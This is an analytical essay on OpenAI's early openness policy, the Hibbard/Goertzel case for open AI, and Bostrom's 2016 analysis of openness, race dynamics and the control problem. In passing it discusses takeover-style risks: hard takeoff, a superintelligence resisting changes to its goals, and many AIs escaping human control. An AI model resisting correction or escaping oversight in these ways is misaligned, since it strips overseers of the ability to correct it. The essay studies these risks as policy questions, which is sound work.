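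He then wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". A company could keep its research secret and still give away its profits or let everyone use its products.

That differs from how Altman had described the plan to Steven Levy three weeks earlier, when he said that an AI surpassing human intelligence would be open source. It also does not fit easily with "Freemind", the name Musk first suggested, in November 2015. According to The Verge, he meant it to convey a digital intelligence "freely available to all", the opposite of what he took to be DeepMind's approach. "Freely available to all" could just about describe a free service running on a company's own computers, but Musk's later account is harder to read that way. In the 2023 post quoted by Fortune (2023), he said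 that OpenAI's being open source was "why I named it 'Open' AI".

Sutskever closed with a remark in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". At the launch, the founders had argued that spreading AI widely would make it safer, but in this email he gave hiring as the only reason for sharing the science. The omission does not show that nobody believed the safety argument, because he was writing a quick note to people who already knew it. Still, it is notable because he was answering a direct challenge to that argument.

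OpenAI did need a way to attract researchers. In February 2016, Brockman told Musk that its new offers were $175,000 in salary plus a $125,000 bonus. One candidate was getting $800,000 a year at Facebook, and Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered a member of the founding team about $1.25 million. Researchers build their reputations on published work, so OpenAI could offer them the freedom to publish instead of matching those sums.

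### What the founders told outsiders

Levy's launch article, *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers* (2015), introduced OpenAI as a venture that "vows to make its results public and its patents royalty-free". In March 2016, a *Wired* fact-checker asked Brockman whether it was accurate to say that OpenAI was giving away "ALL" of its research.

Brockman wrote in his draft answer that giving the research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be wiser not to share a "potentially dangerous technology" straight away. Either way, he wrote, OpenAI would give away the benefits, so that they went to the world and not to any one institution. He sent the draft to Musk for approval, and Musk replied "Sounds good" six hours later.

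This is close to what Sutskever had written in January, with two differences. Sutskever tied secrecy to how close the field was to building advanced AI, whereas Brockman tied it to how dangerous a particular technology was. Under Brockman's rule, a laboratory might withhold a dangerous tool years before human-level AI was built and keep publishing harmless work until then. Brockman also wrote only that some work should not be shared "immediately", which suggests a delay, while Sutskever thought it acceptable not to share the science at all.

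Brockman was preparing to say this to a journalist, so the founders cannot have considered the reservation secret. But it did little to change the public impression. *Wired*'s long article that spring, probably the one the fact-checker was working on, was titled *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free*.

Musk's wording that spring was compatible with either kind of openness. In April, *The New York Times* asked for his reaction after Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg called his fears about AI "hysterical". Musk wrote to his chief of staff that it was wise to be cautious and to make sure that AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". He said this was why he and the others had created OpenAI, but he did not mention open source.

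Google seems to have believed the public message. In May, Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to talk to him. They apparently feared that OpenAI would persuade the public that closed-source AI was wrong. Brockman planned to reassure them, writing that OpenAI had no problem with people keeping things proprietary and might even earn revenue itself one day.

OpenAI was less guarded with officials. In its application for tax exemption on 1 September 2016, eight months after Sutskever's email, it promised to release its results regularly. In August 2017, it told California that it "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". Neither promise was false at the time, because OpenAI was publishing a good deal. But an official who read them would not have guessed that Sutskever, the research director, expected OpenAI to share less later.

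### What Musk agreed to

In its March 2024 post, OpenAI used the January exchange against Musk, who was suing it for abandoning its founding mission. The post said he had "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI" and quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup". The quotation omits the sentence about hard takeoff that comes before it and the remark about recruitment that comes after. OpenAI published the whole email with the post, but the shortened version makes the policy look more like a settled principle than the original does.

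Fortune (2024) reported that Musk had signed off on the idea that OpenAI would not build open-source software for artificial general intelligence. This is slightly overstated. Sutskever had written only that not sharing the science would be acceptable, not that OpenAI had decided to withhold it. Musk's one-word answer, sent after five minutes, is also weak evidence that he had considered every clause.

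Musk's reply to Brockman is better evidence, though people quote it less often. Brockman had asked him specifically whether the answers matched what he would say himself, and the draft included a plain statement that OpenAI might not share everything at once. The two replies make it hard to argue that Musk thought OpenAI had promised to publish all its research for ever. But they do not show that he accepted a company that would keep most of its best work closed and sell access to it, and neither email proposed one.

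The emails are also a selection. OpenAI chose which ones to include in its own posts, and each side in the court case submitted documents it thought would help. The two sides wanted opposite things, which somewhat reduces the risk that important emails were left out. If Musk had an email from early 2016 in which Sutskever or Altman promised permanent openness, he would have had a strong reason to produce it. But the founders also talked over dinner and on the phone, and those conversations are mostly lost.

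The trial did not examine whether Hassabis was right. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, the judge told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity, saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

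## The advocates of open AI and their replies, 2008 to 2016

Hassabis had asked Musk for counter-arguments, and Sutskever's reply offered none. Others had been developing such arguments for years, chiefly Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Ben Goertzel, who co-founded OpenCog, an open-source project aiming at human-level AI. OpenAI's founders had said that many AIs would keep one another in check, while Hibbard and Goertzel put more weight on letting the public see, and help correct, what AI developers were doing.

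### Agents for all of humanity

In *Open Source AI*, a 2008 paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, Hibbard began with specialists who make decisions for other people, as legislators do for citizens and executives do for shareholders. He argued that these specialists may serve themselves instead, and that the essential protection is for the people they represent to be able to see their decisions. The designers of superhuman AI will affect everyone, so in his view they represent all of humanity "whether they like it or not". He said that the law does not recognise this and that the temptation to abuse the position will be intense. He wanted law and public opinion to change so that designers had a duty to represent humanity, and he thought enforcing it would require an open-source design.

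That last step is the hardest to defend, because auditors and inspectors routinely examine secrets the public never sees, and a government inspector could read an AI's code without anyone publishing it. Whether that would be enough depends on how far one trusts the inspector. Scott Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex, trusted the American government to break up an AI monopoly, as it had threatened to do with Microsoft, and to pass complicated regulations against anyone who used AI to exploit people. Hibbard replied in 2016 that such a complex technology was ideal for regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator, and that only an informed public could prevent such capture.

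His example was Volkswagen, which used trade secrecy to hide that its emissions software did not do what the company said. But outside researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road, without seeing the source code. The case supports independent testing at least as well as it supports publication.

Hibbard also considered a comparison with nuclear weapons. He accepted that humanity had arguably benefited from keeping their details secret. But he argued that such weapons can only destroy, so the elites who control them have good reasons not to use them. An elite that used AI selfishly would become more powerful, and could use the AI to stop anyone else from building one.

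Alexander compared AI with nuclear weapons too, but his comparison was about accidents. In it, idealists in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover a design that anyone can build from Model T Ford engine parts, though a small mistake makes it explode on the workbench and destroy half the planet. They post instructions to every household in the world, and within a week everyone is dead. Alexander worried that builders would make mistakes, while Hibbard worried about what the owner of a working AI would choose to do with it. Hibbard's worry matters more if advanced AI turns out to be easy to control.

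### Many minds looking for errors

Hibbard's other main argument for openness was that it would reduce mistakes in AI designs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had proposed designing an AI with a proof that it would stay friendly to humans as it changed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, answered that nobody could prove what an AI would achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky said he meant to prove something only about the AI's intentions. Hibbard thought this distinction failed because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, so a guarantee about its intentions is also a guarantee about what it achieves there.

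If no proof is possible, he wrote, the next best thing is to have as many intelligent people as possible search the design for flaws. Even if one is possible, proposed proofs often contain errors that readers find after publication, and outsiders would still need to check that the real design met the proof's assumptions.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, supported the same idea with Linus's law, a programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." It is named after Linus Torvalds, who started the free operating system Linux. They said that closed projects find it very hard to get the same level of criticism. Hibbard cited his experience with Vis5D, which he released in 1989 and called the first open-source system for three-dimensional visualization. None of the things he had feared before the release happened, though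 he admitted that this was only anecdotal.

Extending this to advanced AI is a problem because people who can read the code can also run it. Alexander described a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is quicker, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and make the race unfair. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world decides when the AI is first run.

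So the extra readers help only if they find a serious flaw before somebody impatient runs the program. With a slow takeoff, they have a fair chance of doing so, and early failures would probably be small enough to learn from. With a hard takeoff, the first bad failure might leave nobody able to fix it. A laboratory could instead let chosen outsiders study its code under supervision, so that none of them could take a copy, though fewer people would then look for errors.

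### Open and closed development compared

Goertzel and Pitt were more tentative than Hibbard. They believed "intuitively" that open development was probably safer, but wrote that it was impossible to compare it rigorously with closed development. They distrusted self-appointed elites who claimed to know what was best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They also doubted that secrecy would work for long, because someone could subvert the leaders of a secretive group, outsiders could take the technology by force, or a member could defect with it.

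However, they accepted that terrorists might fork an open project, copying its code to develop a separate version. They took some comfort in how little use terrorists make of dangerous knowledge that is already public, apparently because few of them can turn it into working technology. They admitted that nobody could say how much protection this lack of skill gave. It gives none against a skilled company or government in a hurry, and an AI able to do the engineering itself would make up for it.

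Most of their nine proposals, such as giving an AI stable goals, would suit a closed laboratory just as well. Three of them lean more heavily on openness:

- Developers should link the AI closely to what Goertzel and Pitt call the Global Brain, meaning people, computers and the internet taken together. The AI could learn ethics from thousands of people at once, for instance by playing characters in online games, and its designers could collect the public's views on what its main goals should be.
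- People who disagree deeply should work out shared values for the AI through long discussions, using methods like those that helped end apartheid in South Africa peacefully. There, opponents explored possible futures together in great detail.
- There should be a community of AIs with similar ethics, so that if one starts to go wrong, the others can correct it.

A company could carry out the first two while keeping its code secret, but it could not easily show the public that it had built the results into the AI.

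The third resembles the founders' claim about many AIs, but Goertzel and Pitt added conditions that the founders left out. The AIs have to share roughly the same ethics, and the scheme works better if they can inspect one another's minds. Goertzel and Pitt also conceded that such a community would not prevent a hard takeoff by one member, though they thought the others might sometimes respond in time.

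Their last proposal was to build advanced AI sooner. They reasoned that the same ideas would produce slower progress on the computers and programming tools of 2012 than on those of 2022, so ethical thinking would have more time to keep up. This is an argument for avoiding a hardware overhang, and it gives a reason to publish ideas early. It also depends on the early work going towards understanding AI as well as building it. Elsewhere in the article, they imagined a cautious team and a hurried one competing with separate versions of the same code, a race very close to the one Alexander described three years later.

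### The petition of March 2016

Hibbard's *AI Development Should Be More Transparent* (2015), published two months before OpenAI's launch, asked only for "the right balance" between companies' reasons for secrecy and the public's interest in knowing what AI was doing. By March 2016 he was campaigning for much more, with an article and a petition calling for AI to be transparent and open. He published them with Goertzel, the roboticist David Hanson, an MIT student named Nick Baladis, and Hruy Tsegaye of iCog Labs, a technology firm in Addis Ababa.

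Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues repeated the argument about finding errors in *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* and added several others. They expected AI to become very good at persuasion, perhaps slipping political or commercial messages into ordinary conversation, and thought people could resist this only if they knew what the AI was for. They also wrote that groups that felt they were falling behind in a race might endanger the public, and that transparency would let the public step in. The 2013 race model does not include a public that can step in, so this argument works only if voters and governments act quickly on what they learn.

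They also argued that poor countries would benefit from open AI. The owner of a proprietary technology often waits to introduce it in a poor country until it can profit there, whereas local enthusiasts could adapt an open technology straight away. Alexander had already dismissed a similar worry, that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor. He pointed out that copying software costs almost nothing and that companies already gave away products as complex as Google Search. But local developers may not be able to adapt a free product to local needs. This argument for openness does not depend on how fast AI takes off, though a real risk of extinction would outweigh it.

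The most useful reply came from Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology. She posted it on 15 March in Hibbard's *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016), a thread in the campaign's discussion group. She agreed that people should know what AI is used for and how it works, but thought it would be dangerous to open-source advanced AI, especially buggy code that could do harm in the hands of laypeople, or code without safeguards against bad actors. *Transparent AI*, by Hibbard, Baladis and colleagues, asked people to sign the petition if they wanted AI "developed and deployed in a transparent and open way", so anyone who agreed with Krakovna could not support transparency without also supporting openness. Like Krakovna, Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, treated openness about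 source code separately from other kinds, in his case openness about safety techniques and goals.

Krakovna also quoted an interview in which an OpenAI researcher said, "We are not obligated to share everything". The researcher called the company's name a misnomer in that sense, though the company shared by default. Goertzel noted on a web page collecting writings on open AI that OpenAI was not then committed to open development for the long term. People on both sides of the debate therefore already knew of the founders' private reservation.

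Bill Hibbard (2016) wanted some limits on what people could build. Replying to another member of the discussion group, he guessed that transparency would be "a matter of scale", with monitoring or inspection depending on how much computing power a project used. He described his political instincts as somewhat libertarian, but he had come to believe that a fully libertarian approach to AI would be a disaster.

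### Who would have the computers

Hibbard answered Alexander on 16 March. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argued that the first human-level AI would need so much computing power that only a few institutions could build it. That AI would already be using its machines fairly efficiently, so it could not suddenly become much more intelligent by using them better. It would also need knowledge, which an AI can gain only as fast as it can interact with the world. Hibbard therefore thought a hard takeoff unlikely.

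He found some support in biology. The diameter of the brain's network (roughly, how many connections separate one neuron from another) stays at about 2.6 across mammal brains that differ ten-thousandfold in volume, because each neuron in a larger brain has more connections. If AI works in a similar way, each increase in its size will take more resources than the last.

Alexander had expected the reverse. He thought researchers might need only a few basic principles, enough to build an AI as clever as a cow, and could then reach human level and beyond by simulating more neurons. Superintelligence would be a matter of "adding another zero". Adding a zero would still mean simulating at least ten times as many neurons, and somebody has to own the machines to do that. If large companies already have plenty of spare machines, as Sutskever suspected in February 2016 that they might, Hibbard's argument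 is much weaker.

If Hibbard was right that only a few large organisations could afford the computers, Dr. Amoral is less of a danger, and the most careless of those organisations sets the pace. Hibbard added that governments could detect secret projects and shut them down. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017) lists signs they could look for, including heavy use of processors, network capacity and electricity.

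But a government might be running the dangerous project itself, and Sutskever's email had specifically described someone unscrupulous who did have overwhelming hardware. Hibbard's position also has an internal difficulty, because a government able to find and stop secret AI projects could inspect closed laboratories too, which would remove much of the need for them to publish their code. The protection he described is also much weaker if a developer releases a trained system's weights and not just its design, since running the system takes far less computing power than training it.

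Hibbard's view of hardware also led him to reject the founders' picture of many roughly equal AIs. An early lead in intelligence would bring in money, which would buy more intelligence, so he expected a few large AIs to shape the world. He thought this made openness more urgent, because the public would have to watch those few closely. "But how do we know 'Dr. Good' really is good?" he asked. Alexander's blunt answer, in his essay, was that it may not matter very much. He would have preferred constitutional government to rule by Google's co-founder Larry Page, but he thought the difference mattered far less than the likely destruction of the human race.

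### Could an open project beat Google?

Goertzel replied to other critics four days later in *Transparent AGI* (2016), a post on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben. Many had said that big companies would dominate AI anyway, because they could buy any small group that made an important advance. Goertzel answered that some people would refuse to sell. OpenAI's backers were already rich, and he called the people behind OpenCog "crazy / idealistic". He argued that if such a group made enough progress to start a movement, it might overtake the companies, much as Linux had in some important ways beaten commercial operating systems.

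This is hard to reconcile with what Hibbard had written that same week. If only a few institutions can afford the computers, idealists who refuse to sell still can't build the first human-level AI. Linux is also a poor comparison, because volunteers could write it on ordinary machines. OpenAI concluded a year later that it would need vast amounts of computing power, and even a laboratory that nobody can buy may need outside money to pay for it.

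Goertzel gave a more original answer to the fear of bad actors. He granted that any particular finished AI might be safer in the hands of a well-chosen group, but he thought critics were wrong to assume that open and closed development would produce the same AI. A large and varied community, free of a company's commercial aims, would probably make a more robust and beneficial one. The choice might then be between a worse AI controlled by a few people and a better one that nobody owned. Openness might increase the risk of a malicious group getting hold of AI, but secrecy might make it more likely that a company or army with narrow goals caused a disaster.

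The case for secrecy depends largely on how the first powerful AI works. Goertzel said that if it rests on one simple trick, there is a reasonable argument for keeping the trick secret, provided one trusts the people who know it. If it is a complicated system with many parts, outside programmers have more to contribute, and secrecy probably won't last, because staff change jobs and governments have spies.

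Alexander's Dr. Amoral is a problem for this comparison because he is careless rather than malicious and might well run an ordinary company. Goertzel expected closed development to make accidents by such companies more likely, but publishing an AI gives every one of them a copy. A better design would have to stay safe even after a hurried company altered it. Goertzel did not claim to have a "knockout argument", and he thought the other side didn't have one either.

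Goertzel also worried less because he thought that intelligence and goals were closely linked in practice, and that a superintelligence was very unlikely to keep a stupid goal. On this view, an unfinished AI in a stranger's hands is much less dangerous. Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of the Singularity Institute, disagreed with him in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). Muehlhauser held that human wishes are complex and easy to get wrong, so a superhuman AI would almost certainly pursue something else and would resist changes to its goals. Neither had evidence from actual advanced systems, and Goertzel remarked that intuition was guiding reason in such debates.

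### Recipes without ingredients

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, thought open algorithms would change less than people expected. He had chaired the conference at which OpenAI launched, and he made his argument three days later in The Guardian's *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (2015). He compared a learning algorithm to a recipe, data to the ingredients and computing power to the kitchen, all of which are needed to make a cake. He wrote that the ideas behind recent progress had all come from universities, and that a lack of data and computing power had held the field back. He suspected that Google and Facebook shared their methods freely because they knew their real value lay in the data they had recorded about their users.

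If so, publishing algorithms would do little to achieve the founders' main aim of taking power away from Google, and little to help Dr. Amoral. Hibbard made the second argument in 2017, quoting Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu, who had said that data was the "defensible barrier" and that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only a year or so. A year could still matter a great deal to a careful team that wanted time for testing.

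Lawrence's remedy was to share data as well, which he expected to be much harder than sharing code. But if a lack of data is what holds careless developers back, sharing it would make AI less safe by giving them what they need. The barrier would also be lower for an AI that could learn from public text or generate its own practice material, and anyone who downloads a trained system's weights can use it without the training data.

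### Goertzel's restatement in 2026

Goertzel still argues for open development, but he has changed his mind about what should be open to copying. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), he wrote that neither openness nor secrecy is safer in itself. Which is safer depends, he argued, on seven conditions, including how fast takeoff is, whether giant computers are needed, how easily outsiders can see what an AI is doing, and whether its stewards are both well-meaning and competent.

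Another is whether someone can copy the AI and run it alone. In 2016, Goertzel counted this as an advantage, since a skilled and altruistic group could take the public code and perfect it. He now says that ordinary open weights are "trivially forkable", because anyone can download them and train away the safety measures. He prefers a network spread over many computers, with reasoning that people can inspect. A stolen copy would lose most of its value once cut off from the rest of the network, though he concedes that a determined government might recreate enough of the network to do without the original. Goertzel is building such a system himself, so he has a stake in the conclusion.

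He also rejects the assumption about hardware that Hibbard's defence depended on. He expects advanced AI to run on scattered, ordinary machines, so governments would have no giant data centers to watch. His own example of what could go wrong is a group of terrorists whose AI is only a tenth as capable as the shared network but might still be able to design a biological weapon that kills most of humanity.

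## Bostrom's 2016 analysis of openness

Goertzel's 2026 view that the safety of openness depends on a list of conditions resembles the approach the philosopher Nick Bostrom took ten years earlier. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and had co-written the 2013 race model. The institute published his "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" as a technical report in 2016. The journal *Global Policy* printed nearly the same text in May 2017, adding a short list of policy implications.

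Bostrom called his conclusions tentative and wrote that he knew of no academic work directly on the question, although Hibbard's 2008 conference paper and Goertzel and Pitt's 2012 article were both about it. He cited neither, so he never directly answered the people who had argued for open AI the longest.

The people Bostrom thanked for comments include DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, but none of OpenAI's. Hassabis had warned Musk in January 2016 that open-sourcing AI could be very dangerous. DeepMind also stood to gain if people accepted that a leading laboratory should protect its lead. However, the acknowledgments don't show what any of the three contributed, and Bostrom had been modeling AI races since before OpenAI existed.

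### Kinds of openness

Bostrom mostly used "openness" in the usual sense of publishing code and findings, but he also considered openness about data, safety techniques, capabilities, goals and governance. A laboratory can be open about some of these and closed about others, and its openness about each can vary in degree. He pointed out that even the most open laboratory of 2016 could go further by installing always-on webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow its research conversations and management meetings.

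Reddel's bachelor's thesis, *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence* (2020), builds on Bostrom's analysis and divides openness further, into eleven dimensions, including when a developer releases something and to whom. People still disagree about how open AI should be. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes participants who broadly agreed that openness takes power away from dominant companies, but some wanted to make it mandatory and others wanted conditions and limits.

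Neither Bostrom nor Reddel listed trained weights as a separate item. In 2016 this was a natural omission, but it affects Bostrom's main argument.

### The near term

For the years before advanced AI, Bostrom asked whether openness makes progress faster and whether faster progress is good.

Publishing existing work spreads it faster. One person's use of a program or an idea doesn't leave less for others, so more people benefit if it is free. Bostrom expected this effect to be small because so much was already public.

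In the longer term, openness also affects how much research firms will fund. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have described a trade-off. A firm with a monopoly on an idea charges more than the idea costs to copy, which is wasteful, but the hope of that profit led the firm to look for the idea. A law or custom that pushed every developer to publish might therefore slow research.

Bostrom gave several reasons why openness would not stop research. Firms do original work partly to understand other people's. Copying takes time, so an inventor has a head start even without secrecy. The inventor may also own something that the idea makes more valuable, as a mining company does when it finds a better way to reach its own ore. A laboratory that lets its researchers publish can hire better people, a motive that Bostrom noted has nothing to do with altruism. Sutskever had given the same motive in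 his January 2016 email. Openness would also save what firms spend on patents and on repeating one another's work. Bostrom could not say in general which effects were larger.

OpenAI's case was simpler because it was a single donor-funded laboratory choosing to publish, with no rule requiring others to do the same. Its openness could still slow progress, since in a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul, a philanthropist's free innovations can drive out a larger amount of commercial research. On balance, though, Bostrom found it plausible that a philanthropist would speed up progress more by funding open science, at least for theory and general methods.

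Bostrom thought faster progress would probably be good in the near term. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, and self-driving vehicles might eventually prevent most of those deaths. He treated job losses as a continuation of the automation that began with the Industrial Revolution, which hurt many people at first and later made society much richer. He concluded that, from this near-term perspective, "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable".

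Bostrom discussed misuse in little depth in this part of the paper. He mentioned terrorists, cyberattacks and the surveillance of dissidents, then set possible benefits against them (better surveillance might also suppress terrorism) without estimating the size of either. He recognized that developers can't publish only the harmless research. They can withhold the code for an autonomous weapon, but basic research in deep learning is valuable because it works on many tasks, and some of those will be harmful.

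### Why speed matters less

Bostrom judged the long-term value of openness by its effects on the control problem and the political problem. He first considered the possibility that openness brings advanced AI sooner, and concluded that this mattered less than how openness affects competition.

Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence could greatly extend lives, each year of delay would deprive those people of the chance to benefit. That matters a great deal to someone who puts existing people first, but to someone who gives future generations equal weight, a few years matter little compared with the risk of losing the whole future. An earlier superintelligence might also prevent some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

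Bostrom argued that openness would leave less time to solve the control problem. He thought safety researchers would probably share most of their work anyway, so a general move towards openness would help capability research more than safety research.

Bostrom considered these effects fairly weak because a marginal increase in openness would change the speed of progress only modestly. He didn't apply the same test to his main argument, which compared fully open development with closed development. A marginal increase in openness might also make only a modest difference to how close the race is.

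This is partly defensible, because a small change in timing can remove a lead. Suppose a project takes twenty years and the leader is six months ahead. If publishing helps the nearest rival finish six months earlier, the lead disappears even though the first AI arrives no sooner.

### The lost pause

If developers all have the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ only in computing power and data. Bostrom therefore expected open development to leave more developers close to the front when superintelligence arrived. The race model he cited here supports only his next step, that a leader with a shorter lead takes fewer precautions. It does not show that openness shortens the lead.

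He then supposed that designing, building and testing a way to control an AI takes six months after the rest of the system works. A developer with an eight-month lead can do this and still finish two months ahead. With only a two-month lead, a rival will pass the developer four months before this work is finished, and may not do the control work at all. Openness, on this argument, takes away the leader's option of pausing.

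Bostrom also expected that, with enough rivals, at least one would be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of waiting, there is a 59% chance that five rivals will all wait, but only a 12% chance that twenty will.

A careful leading developer might also have to accept a weaker AI. In Bostrom's example, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If the code is public and a rival can remove the safety mechanism, the rival can match the leader with 1% of the leader's computing power. A leader that was far enough ahead could run the slower AI for a while and use the time to find a safety method that slowed the AI less, or to reach a worldwide agreement that kept the unsafe version from ever running.

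Bostrom left out trained weights, so he could treat computing power and data as differences between developers that would remain after everyone had the code. But published weights let a rival skip the expensive training, so the argument against openness is stronger for open-weight models than Bostrom made it.

The argument also depends on some assumptions that may not hold. Part of the control work must be impossible until the AI is nearly complete, as Bostrom acknowledged. If researchers could do all of it beforehand, nobody would need to pause. Public code might also shorten the six-month delay, because outsiders could work on the same system at the same time. Bostrom discussed outside help later in the paper but didn't consider whether it would have this effect.

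Bostrom's claim that the leading developer loses by pausing also depends on whoever runs the first superintelligence gaining a large advantage, one that others can't undo by running the same open code a few weeks later. This assumption is plausible in a hard takeoff but much less so in a slow one.

Who publishes also matters. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models developers that each try to maximize their lead over their best rival, or minimize how far they trail it. In the model, a developer that opens its work gains from outside contributions but also helps its competitors, so opening makes sense only if the developer gains at least as much as its best rival. Developers that are far behind are more likely to meet this condition.

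Suppose three laboratories are at 10, 8 and 5 on a scale of progress. If the leader publishes, it gains 1 but the second laboratory gains 2, which cuts the lead from 2 to 1, so the leader stays closed. If the last laboratory publishes, it gains 1, the leader gains 0.5 and the second gains 1.5. The last laboratory has a reason to publish because it is now 4.5 behind the leader instead of 5, but the leader's lead over the second again falls from 2 to 1. A leader can therefore lose its chance to pause because others publish, which makes the danger harder to avoid than Bostrom's focus on the leader suggests. Mladenovic and colleagues left safety out of their model and treated more scientific progress as simply better.

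Secrecy may not preserve a lead for long either. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how quickly different groups find a substitute for an AI that its developer withholds, whether by stealing it, training a copy on its outputs, developing their own or using a foreign release. In the baseline, a sophisticated adversary takes about 1.05 years on average. If a rival laboratory were equally quick, a closed leader would have a 62% chance of keeping a six-month lead over it. Against five such rivals acting independently, the chance would fall to 9%. Commey chose the rate for illustration and was studying misuse, not races between laboratories. Still, the calculation shows that a leader with several capable rivals may be unable to pause even if it publishes nothing.

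*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a paper on AI release and security vulnerabilities, gives some support to the idea that a temporary lead has value. In its model, releasing an AI to everyone at once leads to a race in which both sides must keep working to stay level, while a temporary gap in capability makes people better off. The size of the benefit is uncertain because another AI, GPT-5.1, estimated each AI's capabilities, which were not measured directly.

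Researchers now apply the same worry to countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warned that a contest between the United States and China to be first could become a race to the bottom on safety. They also noted that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If so, a country that wants time to test its AI will need an agreement with its rival more than it needs secrecy.

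### Who gains power

A closer race makes it harder for one developer to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, which was part of Musk's case for OpenAI. Bostrom accepted this point and gave a self-interested version in a footnote. A future civilization could be so rich, he argued, that a person would gain far more from getting a small share of its resources than from turning that small share into a large one. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might therefore prefer a close race, because it makes it more likely that everyone gets a share.

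Openness also affects who is likely to gain influence. If algorithms are freely available, owning computers matters more. Computing power is spread across many countries, money can buy it, and governments can control it to some extent, so influence over the future would roughly follow existing wealth and power. A breakthrough in algorithms, by contrast, could come from one company or a handful of people. Readers who trust existing governments and the public more than whichever laboratory succeeds would count this in favor of openness.

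But if enough hardware already exists and only ideas are missing, openness could help a small group instead. Bostrom illustrated this in a footnote with a simple model in which an AI needs k key ideas and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. A lone researcher who works for y years has a probability p = 1 − e^(−ry) of finding a given idea and p^k of finding them all. For a team of n researchers, these probabilities are q = 1 − e^(−rny) and q^k, so the team is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed.

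Bostrom gave only the formulas. If r is 0.1, the work lasts 5 years and the team has 10 researchers, then p is about 0.393 and q is about 0.993.

| Ideas needed | Lone researcher succeeds | Team succeeds | Team's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 99% | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 15% | 99% | 6.4 times |
| 5 | 0.9% | 97% | 103 times |

If no group publishes its work, every group must find all five ideas by itself, and a lone researcher has almost no chance of doing so. If others have published four of them, the researcher needs to find only one more.

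The effect is larger when there are many small groups. If a hundred lone researchers who keep their work to themselves join the race, one of them finishes before the team only about 10% of the time when everyone needs all five ideas. When four ideas are public, a lone researcher finds the last one before the team does 91% of the time, because the lone researchers outnumber the team ten to one.

Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out hardware. If using the last idea takes a huge data center, the lone researchers can't compete and the owners of data centers have the advantage. Bostrom was unsure whether hardware or ideas would be scarcer, so he couldn't say whether openness would strengthen or weaken those who already hold power.

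### One authority or many

Bostrom also worried that a world with many AI powers might be unable to coordinate. He used the word "singleton" for a world order with one highest decision-making agency, able to solve global coordination problems. A singleton need not be a dictatorship, because many people could have a say in its decisions, so someone can want one and still oppose a small group taking over the future. Bostrom thought openness made a singleton less likely, since more groups would hold advanced AI at the start and would all have to agree.

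Bostrom's main reason for wanting global coordination was that attack may be much easier than defence. For example, it might become cheap to engineer a microbe that devastates the natural environment, while protecting against it remains extremely expensive. If many independent groups can make the microbe, one of them will eventually release it by accident, in a war, as part of a blackmail attempt or out of a desire for destruction. OpenAI's founders hoped that many good actors would contain a bad one, but in such a case no number of good actors would be enough.

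Bostrom was also concerned about digital minds. Their owners would have an incentive to keep copying them until an additional copy earned only enough to pay for its electricity and hardware. Vast numbers of minds might then work as hard as they could for bare subsistence. A country that passed laws to protect them would lose business to countries that didn't.

Bostrom judged that a closer race was probably bad for the political problem overall, from the standpoint of reducing existential risk. He called the lower chance of a monopoly "attractive" but thought the lower chance of a singleton "might be catastrophic". However, a singleton run by a small group could make a terrible outcome permanent. His judgment depends on how likely that is compared with a disaster caused by poor coordination, but he didn't estimate this.

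Others in the field were less sure that openness was more dangerous than concentrating control of AI. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) called Bostrom's paper "thorough" but reported that people who work on AI safety disagreed about openness. She wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create human-level AI and determine its values.

### Many AIs with the same flaw

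OpenAI's founders had also suggested that many AIs would keep one another in check. Bostrom replied that many AIs might still not act in humans' interests or stay under human control. He pointed out that competition among many modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet. This analogy assumes that the AIs have already escaped control, whereas the founders pictured most of them still serving people.

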